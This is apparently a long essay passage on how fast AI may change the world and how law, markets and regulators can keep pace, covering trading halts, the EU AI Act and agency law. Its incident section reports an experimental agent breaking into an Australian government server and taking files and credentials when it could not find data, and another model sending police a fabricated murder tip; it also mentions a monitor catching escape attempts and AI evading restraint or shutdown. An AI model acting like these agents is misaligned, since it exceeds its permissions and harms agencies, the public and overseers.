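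Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its effects lie outside the AI and a better design wouldn't remove them. They also note that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made remarkably accurate forecasts in 2021 of the technology's development, but poor ones of its effects on society. Such effects don't always come late, however. AI companions caught most observers by surprise, while the election manipulation that many had thought imminent didn't materialise.

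In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will do more to set the pace of change. They complain that those who predict a century of progress in a few years often ignore organisational and regulatory obstacles, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who lists such obstacles and discusses clinical trials at some length. The real disagreement is about how quickly AI could help remove these obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues want research on this, including whether computer models could replace some drug testing.

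Slow diffusion gives less protection against harm than Narayanan and Kapoor imply. They say that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But a company can deploy a model internally on the day it finishes training, and criminals can use AI before hospitals and law firms adopt it. A few skilled users may be enough to cause serious damage, even though slow diffusion limits how fast the average workplace changes.

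### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, makes the most detailed case for rapid change despite these limits. They think advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. On that timeline, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

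The estimate is based on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and Forethought calculates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster. If human labour grew at the full 5 per cent, AI labour would multiply about 26-fold each year. The main reasons are that developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power for training each year, better algorithms make training about three times as efficient, and improvements after training add roughly another factor of three. In this account, AI labour is still small compared with human labour, but once it catches up, total research effort would rise sharply.

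A rough calculation shows how much growth the estimate really needs. If human research effort rises by 5 per cent a year for a century, the total, measured in years of today's effort, is

(1.05<sup>100</sup> − 1) / 0.05 ≈ 2,610

Suppose AI begins by matching today's human research effort. If its labour then multiplies 26-fold each year, it completes the century's worth of research during the fourth year. If its labour triples each year, it finishes in the eighth year, and if it doubles, in the twelfth. AI labour could therefore grow at a rate far below Forethought's figure and still complete that research within a decade.

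The assumption that all this labour would count as research is more doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues report that they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. But they tested the agents of 2026, and Forethought's claim is about later systems that can replace human researchers.

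Even perfect AI researchers would face the delays that Kelly and Amodei describe. By Amdahl's law, progress can't become ten times faster if more than a tenth of the time goes into steps that AI can't shorten. A treatment that needs five consecutive two-year rounds of testing will take ten years, no matter how many other treatments AI tests at the same time.

Forethought expects uneven progress, with the largest speedups in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development. A century of progress in a decade would then be an average, with some fields moving much faster and others hardly speeding up. Amodei's similar estimate for biology adds only a little support, because it also relies on a judgement about how far intelligence can replace experiments.

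The estimate seems plausible for work that computers can test, but much less certain for the rest of technology. Even a smaller speedup would matter, because thirty years of progress in a decade would leave lawmakers a third of the time they are used to. Forethought compares experiencing the full speedup to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### From mathematics to construction

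Mathematics is the field that depends least on the physical world. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can often check it, which helps explain why AI solved so many famous problems in 2026. But as Luuk observes, a theorem doesn't give anyone control over the physical world until someone uses it to build something.

Software is almost as quick to test, but other people usually have to accept a change before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could secure their software, and that within about a month they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

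Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, were much slower. Mythos Preview flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in more than a thousand such projects. By late May, security experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. A typical repair took two weeks, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

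The count of 75 understates the eventual response because many reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced repairs. Companies that fixed their own code moved much faster. They repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using another model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. The delay in open-source projects therefore comes mostly from how people organise the work, and more staff or better tools could shorten it. Until the flaws are fixed, attackers with a similar model could find and use them.

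In medicine, experiments on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need a very large study to be sure of the benefit. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many patients. If AI designed drugs with much larger effects, trials could be smaller and quicker.

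Regulators can also save time. They authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines after about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. According to Forethought, the American regulator held a key meeting on one of the vaccines almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required it to give 15 days' public notice. Governments can change such rules, but a side effect that appears after five years will not show up in a one-year trial. Treatments for ageing are even harder to test quickly, unless scientists find early signs that reliably predict whether a treatment will work decades later.

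Construction is harder to speed up. AI can finish a design in an afternoon, but builders still need land, permits, materials and workers, and engineers commonly test concrete for its full strength 28 days after pouring it. Better planning and robots that work through the night could shorten a project considerably, but it would still take far longer than a software update. AI itself depends on construction for its chip factories and power supply.

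### What the statistics show so far

Even in software, much of the extra work that AI makes possible has not reached users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise to match. Some of the additional code may improve existing products without affecting these counts, but a programmer's output is a poor measure of how fast the world is changing.

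The wider economy shows no sudden change either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 33 years. It would have to rise about 23 per cent a year to fit a century of such growth into a decade.

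This is good evidence that AI had not transformed the American economy by the autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence about the future, because firms had had the most capable agents for only a few months, and factories also took a long time to benefit from electricity. National averages can also miss abrupt changes in a single field. For example, the productivity figures could not show that volunteers were facing too many serious software flaws to repair them all.

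## When machines act faster than people can respond

Even in an economy that changes slowly, some machines act too quickly for anybody to intervene. For example, Sandberg notes that a car airbag's control unit decides within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to inflate the bag. Car-safety law doesn't have to work in milliseconds, because regulators can test the design beforehand. They have had plenty of time to do so, since electronics could already make this decision in the early 1970s.

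The airbag acts fast, but the technology behind it developed slowly. The no-gradualism assumption often rests on inferring fast development from fast action. Clock speed and thinking speed concern how fast a machine acts, while the claim that law can't adapt in stages concerns how much machines change over the years. Vinge's sped-up prisoner might well outtalk guards who think a million times more slowly, but we can't infer from this how many years it would take to build such a prisoner, or how long a parliament would have to decide whether anyone should.

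AI can also advance quickly even when each system works slowly. Suppose an AI takes a week to write each report, but its developer replaces it with a much better AI every two months. A supervisor could easily stop any report, but legislators would struggle to keep their rules up to date.

### Why a late correction can make things worse

Sandberg treats control as a matter of timing. A controller, such as a thermostat, a helmsman or a government, measures something and corrects it. If the correction comes too late, it responds to a situation that no longer exists.

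Suppose a boat has been heading 10 degrees to the left of its course for several minutes, and the helmsman corrects half of the error every minute. If his compass reading is current, the error shrinks to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. If the reading is always three minutes old, he keeps turning after the boat is back on course. It swings 12.5 degrees too far to the right, then 15 degrees too far to the left, and the swings keep growing. He could avoid this by correcting only a tenth of the error each minute, but the boat would take much longer to return to its course.

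Whether a delay matters depends on how fast the situation changes. Sandberg points out that if the controller and the thing it controls both speed up, nothing changes. Control fails when only the thing being controlled speeds up, because response time then exceeds warning time. One of his examples is nuclear missiles. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just about long enough for the two governments to talk by telephone. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes about five minutes, and that would still be true if missile technology did not change for the next fifty years.

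People can cope with short warnings if they decide in advance what to do. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them. Sandberg thinks governments could do something similar in a takeoff that was too fast for careful deliberation but not instantaneous, by starting "cached" actions they had planned earlier. He also observes that organisations tend to leave fast decisions to their lower levels, because a problem may change before the people at the top understand it.

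### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated share trading is one of the best-documented cases of machines acting faster than people can respond. It became possible in the 1990s, and by Sandberg's account delays fell from about a second around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. Regulators therefore had a decade to watch trading get faster, but the 2010 flash crash was over in little more than half an hour.

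It began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), says that sellers were having trouble finding buyers by mid-afternoon. The main events, in New York time, were these:

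- **2:32 p.m.** An investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth over $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought many of these contracts and now began to sell them. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** The high-frequency programs traded 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7 per cent.
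- **2:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to recover.
- **2:45 to 3:00.** Buyers vanished from the market for many individual shares. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, or about 9 per cent, but it finished the day down only 348.

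According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the selling program sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 9,000 in the next. This rule works well when high volume means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster just as real buyers became scarce. It finished in about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

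The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, wrote the official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It describes a large automated sale in an already stressed market, followed by two shortages of buyers, first for the E-Mini and then for individual shares. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives figures for the E-Mini shortage. Between 2:32 and 2:45, sellers who were not just trading in and out sold about 80,000 contracts net, while similar buyers bought only about 50,000.

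The sale alone can't explain the crash. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, while prices were rising. It sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, but by then buyers had come back. This supports Chilton's view that there was no single culprit. In 2015 American prosecutors also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash. The following year he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, so it took more than five years to establish part of what had happened.

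The five-second halt worked without anyone having to understand all this. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, instructions to sell automatically if a price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. IFM (2011), a publication of an educational body for the futures industry, explains that the exchange's system paused the market when stop-loss orders threatened to cause trades outside a permitted range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The halt began exactly when the E-Mini reached its low for the day. That timing is evidence that the halt caused the recovery, though a single case doesn't prove it.

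### How well the remedies worked

Investigators took far longer than five seconds to report. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) say in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that SEC and CFTC staff published a preliminary report after twelve days. The final report took almost five months, and the SEC approved the first new safeguard before it came out.

| Remedy | How it works | Time from the crash until it took effect |
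|---|---|---|
| Pauses for single shares | Trading stops for five minutes if a share's price moves 10 per cent within five minutes | Five weeks |
| Price bands | No trades may take place too far from the average price of the past five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds | Two years and eleven months |
| New market-wide halts | Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, again at 13 per cent, and for the day at 20 per cent | Two years and eleven months |
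| Deliberate delay | The trading venue IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds | Over three years, and six before IEX became a stock exchange |

The United States introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. But they required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, so the flash crash didn't set them off.

The pauses for single shares were a quick stopgap, and their weakness became clear in August 2012. Faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made unintended trades for 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. The trades involved shares in 154 companies, most of which moved by less than 10 per cent, so pauses triggered by price changes were a poor way to catch the fault. A limit on the firm's own orders could have stopped the trading much sooner.

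On 24 August 2015, price bands caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 securities, mainly exchange-traded funds. Shares in these funds should be worth about as much as the investments the funds hold, but some fell far below that value, and the pauses made it harder for traders to close the gap. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

No fall was large enough to trigger the new market-wide halts until March 2020, when the pandemic triggered them on four days. They worked as designed, but on three of those days the S&P 500 closed lower than when trading had stopped. A pause gives people time to think, but in this case investors still had good reasons to sell.

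Trading halts can also backfire. In January 2016, China began pausing stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closing the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, and the authorities abandoned the system that week. Critics thought traders had rushed to sell before the market could close.

Sandberg says that an automatic halt needs a trigger broad enough to catch dangerous events but not so sensitive that it causes false alarms. American regulators missed a dangerous event in 2010 and arguably had many false alarms in 2015. He adds that a halt may let through anything its designers didn't describe, which can create a false sense of security. For instance, prices and volumes may look normal while investments that used to move independently begin to move together, so one shock could hit them all.

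The deliberate delay instead reduces the advantage of traders who are a few microseconds faster than everyone else. It is far too short for a person to step in and would hardly have altered a thirteen-minute slide, so later crashes are a weak test of it.

### Laws that depend on slowness

Machine speed can cause problems without any sudden event. *Speed*, a chapter of a book on regulating AI (Chesterman, 2021), starts with records such as divorce proceedings. These were officially public, but an acquaintance was unlikely to find them when the only copy was on paper in a government office. Searchable databases removed this "practical obscurity", so the same legal right of public access reduced privacy much more than before.

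Chesterman sees similar threats in securities regulation and competition law, where computers do lawful things, such as comparing and adjusting prices, much faster than lawmakers expected. Suppose one petrol station cuts its price and its rival takes a day to match it. The first station gains a day of extra customers. If both stations use software that matches prices within a minute, a cut attracts few extra customers, so both may keep their prices high. Drivers then pay more although the owners never agreed to this, and competition law is aimed largely at agreements.

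A trading halt would not help here. Chesterman says that slowing decisions with such devices will not solve every problem raised by the speed of AI. But he regards many of these problems as practical rather than conceptual, and says they also arise with other technologies. That suggests legislators can often deal with them by amending existing rules, provided they notice when a rule depends on people being slow.

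### What AI developers can borrow from markets

Automatic limits transfer fairly well to AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects a model's attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. As with the five-second halt, people write the rule at their own pace and a machine applies it faster than they could.

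Slowing the process can also work. If an AI agent drafts a payment in a second, its software could still hold the payment for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it. But a reviewer who spends one minute on each action can check only 480 in an eight-hour day. If an agent takes thousands of actions a day, human approval would have to be limited to the few that are costly or hard to undo.

AI agents lack other features of markets that help people limit damage. The E-Mini traded on a single exchange, which could stop the whole market at once. AI agents run on computers belonging to many companies in many countries, and stopping one copy leaves the others running. People can also spot trouble in a market by watching its public price, but there is no single number they can watch to tell that an agent is causing harm. And exchanges were able to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices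 in the flash crash, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential file once an intruder has read it.

Fast development also makes limits go out of date sooner. Price bands took almost three years to introduce, and at recent rates of progress, a limit designed for today's AI could be badly out of date in that time. Because machines act so fast, people have to set limits in advance, and they have to revise those limits more often when AI is developing quickly.

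### Two incidents that took months to report

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent, an experimental model, had the task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When it couldn't find the answer, it discovered a way to run commands on the server and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

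Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

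The agent's work on the site took about an hour, and the news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. About nine-tenths of that time passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that investigators would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion. A quick response couldn't have prevented the breach, but it would have let the agency repair the website sooner. Staff confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was still there, so other intruders could have used it for almost three months.

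OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Even so, the email appears to have been wrong on one point. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but IT-Online's account of the company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, afterwards told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

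The second incident was less serious but took almost as long to report. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* says that the model had been making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, which the designers hadn't thought of. A trading halt can fail in the same way if its trigger is too narrow.

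Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so an automatic filter was the only safeguard that worked in time.

In both cases, noticing the incident took longer than any later stage, and the agents' speed had little to do with the delay. The companies discovered both incidents long after the agents had finished, so they would still have found out months later if the agents had worked a hundred times more slowly. A faster legislature wouldn't have helped either, unless it had already passed a law requiring companies to monitor their agents and report incidents promptly.

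The companies have since shortened the first stage. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare breach and called staff to review it urgently. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and added measures that detect and block such behaviour. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that when Anthropic tested these measures on the cases it had disclosed, they blocked all of them. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so new incidents would be a harder test.

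## Preparing law and society when the pace is uncertain

Before the Medicare breach, Australian legislators could have required prompt reports of such incidents only if they had foreseen that an agent looking up medicine costs might break into a government website.

Law usually comes after the technology it regulates. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named this delay "cultural lag". One of his main examples was factory accidents. Machinery was injuring many American workers by the 1870s, but most states had no workers' compensation laws until the 1910s.

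Acting sooner has its own problems, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

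Skladany describes the same dilemma for AI in *Adaptive AI Laws*. Legislators who act too early may discourage useful discoveries, but if they wait too long, the harm may already be spreading and a new group of billionaires may have enough influence to shape the rules.

Faster change makes the dilemma worse because it shortens the period in which legislators understand a problem and can still fix it easily. Suppose that period normally lasts ten years. If change happens ten times as fast, the period lasts one year, and a law that still takes three years to pass will come too late.

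Law can seem further behind AI than it is, because old laws often cover new technology. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines a start-up whose founder gives the work to AI agents. One agent collects data from websites, another looks for ideas in patent databases, and a third writes optimistic forecasts for investors. Contract, patent and fraud law already govern such conduct. It is harder to decide who should be held responsible when no person chose the particular act.

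### How long AI laws take

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to regulate AI in general. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a deal in December 2023, and that the act entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the stages in which the act's rules start to apply.

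The rules for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, education and policing, have taken longest. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they were due to start in August 2026. The EU adopted a postponement on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before that deadline.

The main official reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, with an initial deadline of 30 April 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen says the delay would ensure that standards and guidelines were in place before the rules applied. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes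 are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time. Missing standards are a good reason to delay the rules, but a delay doesn't speed up work on the next set of standards.

| Measure | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses of AI | Proposal, April 2021 | Applied, February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Applied, August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
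| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk AI | Proposal, April 2021 | Due to apply, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU rules for high-risk AI inside products | Proposal, April 2021 | Due to apply, August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| EU ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes | Proposal to amend the act, November 2025 | Applied, December 2026 | About 1 year |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | First mandate for talks, 2013 | Decision to develop rules, November 2026 | 13 years |

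The slow procedure had one advantage. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but negotiators were still at work when OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, so they could add some. The ban on sexual deepfakes shows that the EU can act within about a year when the problem is narrow and few people defend the practice.

The UN talks concern weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate to 2013, when countries agreed only to an informal meeting of experts. On 21 November 2026, countries agreed to develop an international instrument within two years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

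"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The talks on these weapons would have been slow even if the technology had stood still, because they require consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) explains that a single country can therefore block a proposal that all the others accept. It says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly done so. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, a 2024 resolution on the weapons passed by 166 votes to 3.

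Governments that wanted to ban landmines avoided this obstacle in the 1990s by negotiating outside the UN forum. They finished a treaty in little more than a year, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A quicker procedure can therefore produce rules that don't bind the countries that matter most.

American states have moved much faster than either the EU or the UN. In 2025, 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Many were narrow, and the count doesn't measure how well they work. California's law on the most advanced models took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after it was introduced, although the governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024.

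The Californian law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after its security team recorded it, so a similar deadline in Australia would have roughly halved that part of the delay. But California's definition of a critical incident is narrow and probably wouldn't have covered the breach.

### Changing the law in steps

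Courts can adapt the law without forecasting anything, because they rule on disputes that have already happened. The economist Amar Bhidé favours this case-by-case approach to AI. In an early example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in November 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal didn't need a new law on chatbots. It applied the ordinary law on careless false statements and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

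That decision came fifteen months after the bad advice, and bigger cases usually take longer. Courts also rely on a victim who notices the harm, can afford to sue and finds a defendant able to pay. Lawsuits are much better suited to frequent, modest harms that money can repair than to a catastrophe, because the first catastrophe might be the one people most needed to prevent.

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White proposed a step-by-step approach to the legal status of AI. They would start with agency law, which covers people who act for others. When a shop assistant sells someone a coat, the contract is between the customer and the shop. What the assistant learns at work can also count as the shop's knowledge. Chopra and White would extend both principles to software.

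Suppose a firm lets an AI agent spend up to $10,000 on office supplies, and the agent orders a million dollars' worth. If the agent is legally just a tool, a court might hold the firm to the order as if a manager had signed it. Under agency law, the court would ask whether the supplier had good reason to think the agent had permission.

Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and the Law*, emphasises that this first step is modest. Legal personhood would let an AI system hold rights and duties, as a company does. Chopra thinks the law could already justify personhood for making contracts, but that agency law would achieve the same results with less upheaval. He would delay personhood until AI systems have a rich and complex enough place in social and economic life.

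Legal scholars discussed the book in an online symposium, which Chopra describes in *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents*. He says that Deborah DeMott, an expert on agency law, questioned exactly how agency law fits software. Ian Kerr thought AI might need entirely new legal categories, but still saw the slow steps of the common law as the best way to deal with it. Chopra agreed with this gradual approach and expected the law mostly to be catching up with the technology.

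Simon Chesterman also opposes personhood for now. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that is its own legal person. After a crash, the manufacturer could say that the car should pay, even though the car might own nothing. He would instead strengthen existing law by requiring traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and insurance or other financial security. One option he gives for later, close to Chopra and White's first step, is to let AI systems act for people in limited fields such as trading or logistics, but never in their own name.

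Chesterman doubts that this would be enough for superintelligence. Licences, liability and penalties work only if the state can compel obedience, and a system whose abilities far exceed those of people might predict and avoid any attempt to restrain it. He thinks such systems could force a fundamental change in how people understand law.

Kolt reaches a similar conclusion after considering what would happen if lawmakers tried to punish AI agents directly, by confiscating their assets or shutting them down. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, people may be unable to shut down a system more capable than themselves, and the threat of punishment might not deter agents anyway. Kolt considers training agents to obey the law out of duty, rather than only when the penalty outweighs the gain from breaking it. Researchers do not yet know whether they can do this reliably.

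Kolt also expects AI to write, interpret and enforce the law, as well as be subject to it. For instance, an agent that drafted rules on cryptocurrency could make them lenient towards its own transactions. Agency law does little to address this problem, because it is based on the assumption that someone else has written the rules.

These objections concern systems much more capable than those that courts deal with today, and Kolt doesn't say when such systems will arrive. The objections are a reason to study deeper reforms early, but not to grant personhood early. Legislators can easily change an insurance requirement that turns out badly, whereas Chesterman observes that entities recognized as legal persons rarely lose that status. Starting with agency law therefore keeps more options open. But if progress is fast, governments will need other measures too, because courts may still be deciding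 cases about systems that nobody uses any more.

### When early preparation is worth the cost

A government doesn't have to know how fast AI will develop to decide whether to prepare. Let p be the chance that the harm will come sooner than an unprepared government could respond. Let H be the harm that preparation would avoid in that case, and C the cost of preparing. Preparing early is worth it on average if

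p × H > C

The cost has to include the damage that a mistaken early rule might do, such as keeping a useful medical product off the market.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government could spend $200 million on an emergency law, extra staff and better monitoring, which would avoid $10 billion of harm if change is fast. The law also has a 30 per cent chance of being badly designed and costing the economy $1 billion before legislators repeal it, which adds an expected $300 million. The total expected cost, C, is then $500 million, and preparation is worthwhile if the probability of fast change, p, is greater than 5 per cent.

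Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the government would have enough time should still support this law, because the remaining 10 per cent chance that change will be too fast makes the expected benefit $1 billion, twice the cost. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that change will be too fast should support it too. Only someone more than 95 per cent sure that there will be enough time should oppose it.

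The same people would disagree about more expensive measures. A heavy restriction that cost $5 billion and avoided the same $10 billion of harm would be worthwhile only if p were above 50 per cent. Uncertainty about speed is therefore a good argument for cheap preparation, but not for every restriction that might help.

Some early arguments for preparation relied on much more confidence in fast change than the 6 per cent chance that was enough to justify preparing in the example above. *Germinating Seeds of Agency*, a 2011 Stanford Law School blog post, called for an AI-friendly legal regime and recommended a uniform act on transactions by AI. It relied on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions that technology would keep advancing exponentially and vastly exceed human abilities.

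The strong form of the assumption that change won't be gradual can even weaken the case for preparing. If change were so sudden that no preparation could help, the government should save its money. Anyone who cites speed as a reason to prepare therefore has to explain how a particular measure would still work when events move fast.

Nobody can measure p or H precisely, and a large enough guess for H would justify almost anything. A government can partly protect itself from bad guesses by choosing measures that are useful however fast AI develops. Incident reports, for example, help regulators even if AI develops slowly. The government can also make early rules easier to correct, as Collingridge recommended for decisions about technology in general.

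### Rules that can change faster

Deciding beforehand what will happen when AI reaches a certain point can shorten response time. Trading halts work like this within seconds, but the method can also suit changes that take months. Skladany proposes laws with several branches, each taking effect under different conditions. If jobs disappeared, unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich would rise automatically. If employment grew, workers might get better sick leave and companies smaller subsidies. Some rules would use a sliding scale, so that safety requirements became stricter as models became more powerful.

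Skladany expects such laws to encourage legislators to think through several futures without committing to one. AI companies would also know in advance which rules they would face. Some companies have already promised to add specific safeguards if their models gain certain dangerous abilities. But Skladany points out that these promises don't cover every company, carry no penalties, and let private firms decide what is safe enough.

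Since 1970, the United States has used an automatic trigger to extend unemployment benefits. Workers in a state can receive extra weeks of payments when its unemployment rate is high enough and has risen enough compared with the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer rising by this measure. Workers in many states would have lost the extra weeks, so in 2010 Congress let states compare with an earlier year. The trigger saved time in ordinary recessions, but legislators still had to watch for cases its designers hadn't expected.

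Triggers based on AI's abilities are harder to design than ones based on unemployment, because the abilities are harder to measure. A law might require extra security once a model can complete tasks that take a person 20 hours. METR's range for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so it would have been unclear whether the rule applied. The law could use the top of the range, which would cause more false alarms, or the bottom, which would miss dangerous models more often. The law would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, or a developer could avoid the trigger by not releasing its best system.

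Computing power is easier to measure than ability, but it is a poor substitute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then in three years a model as capable as one trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would need only about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, far below the threshold.

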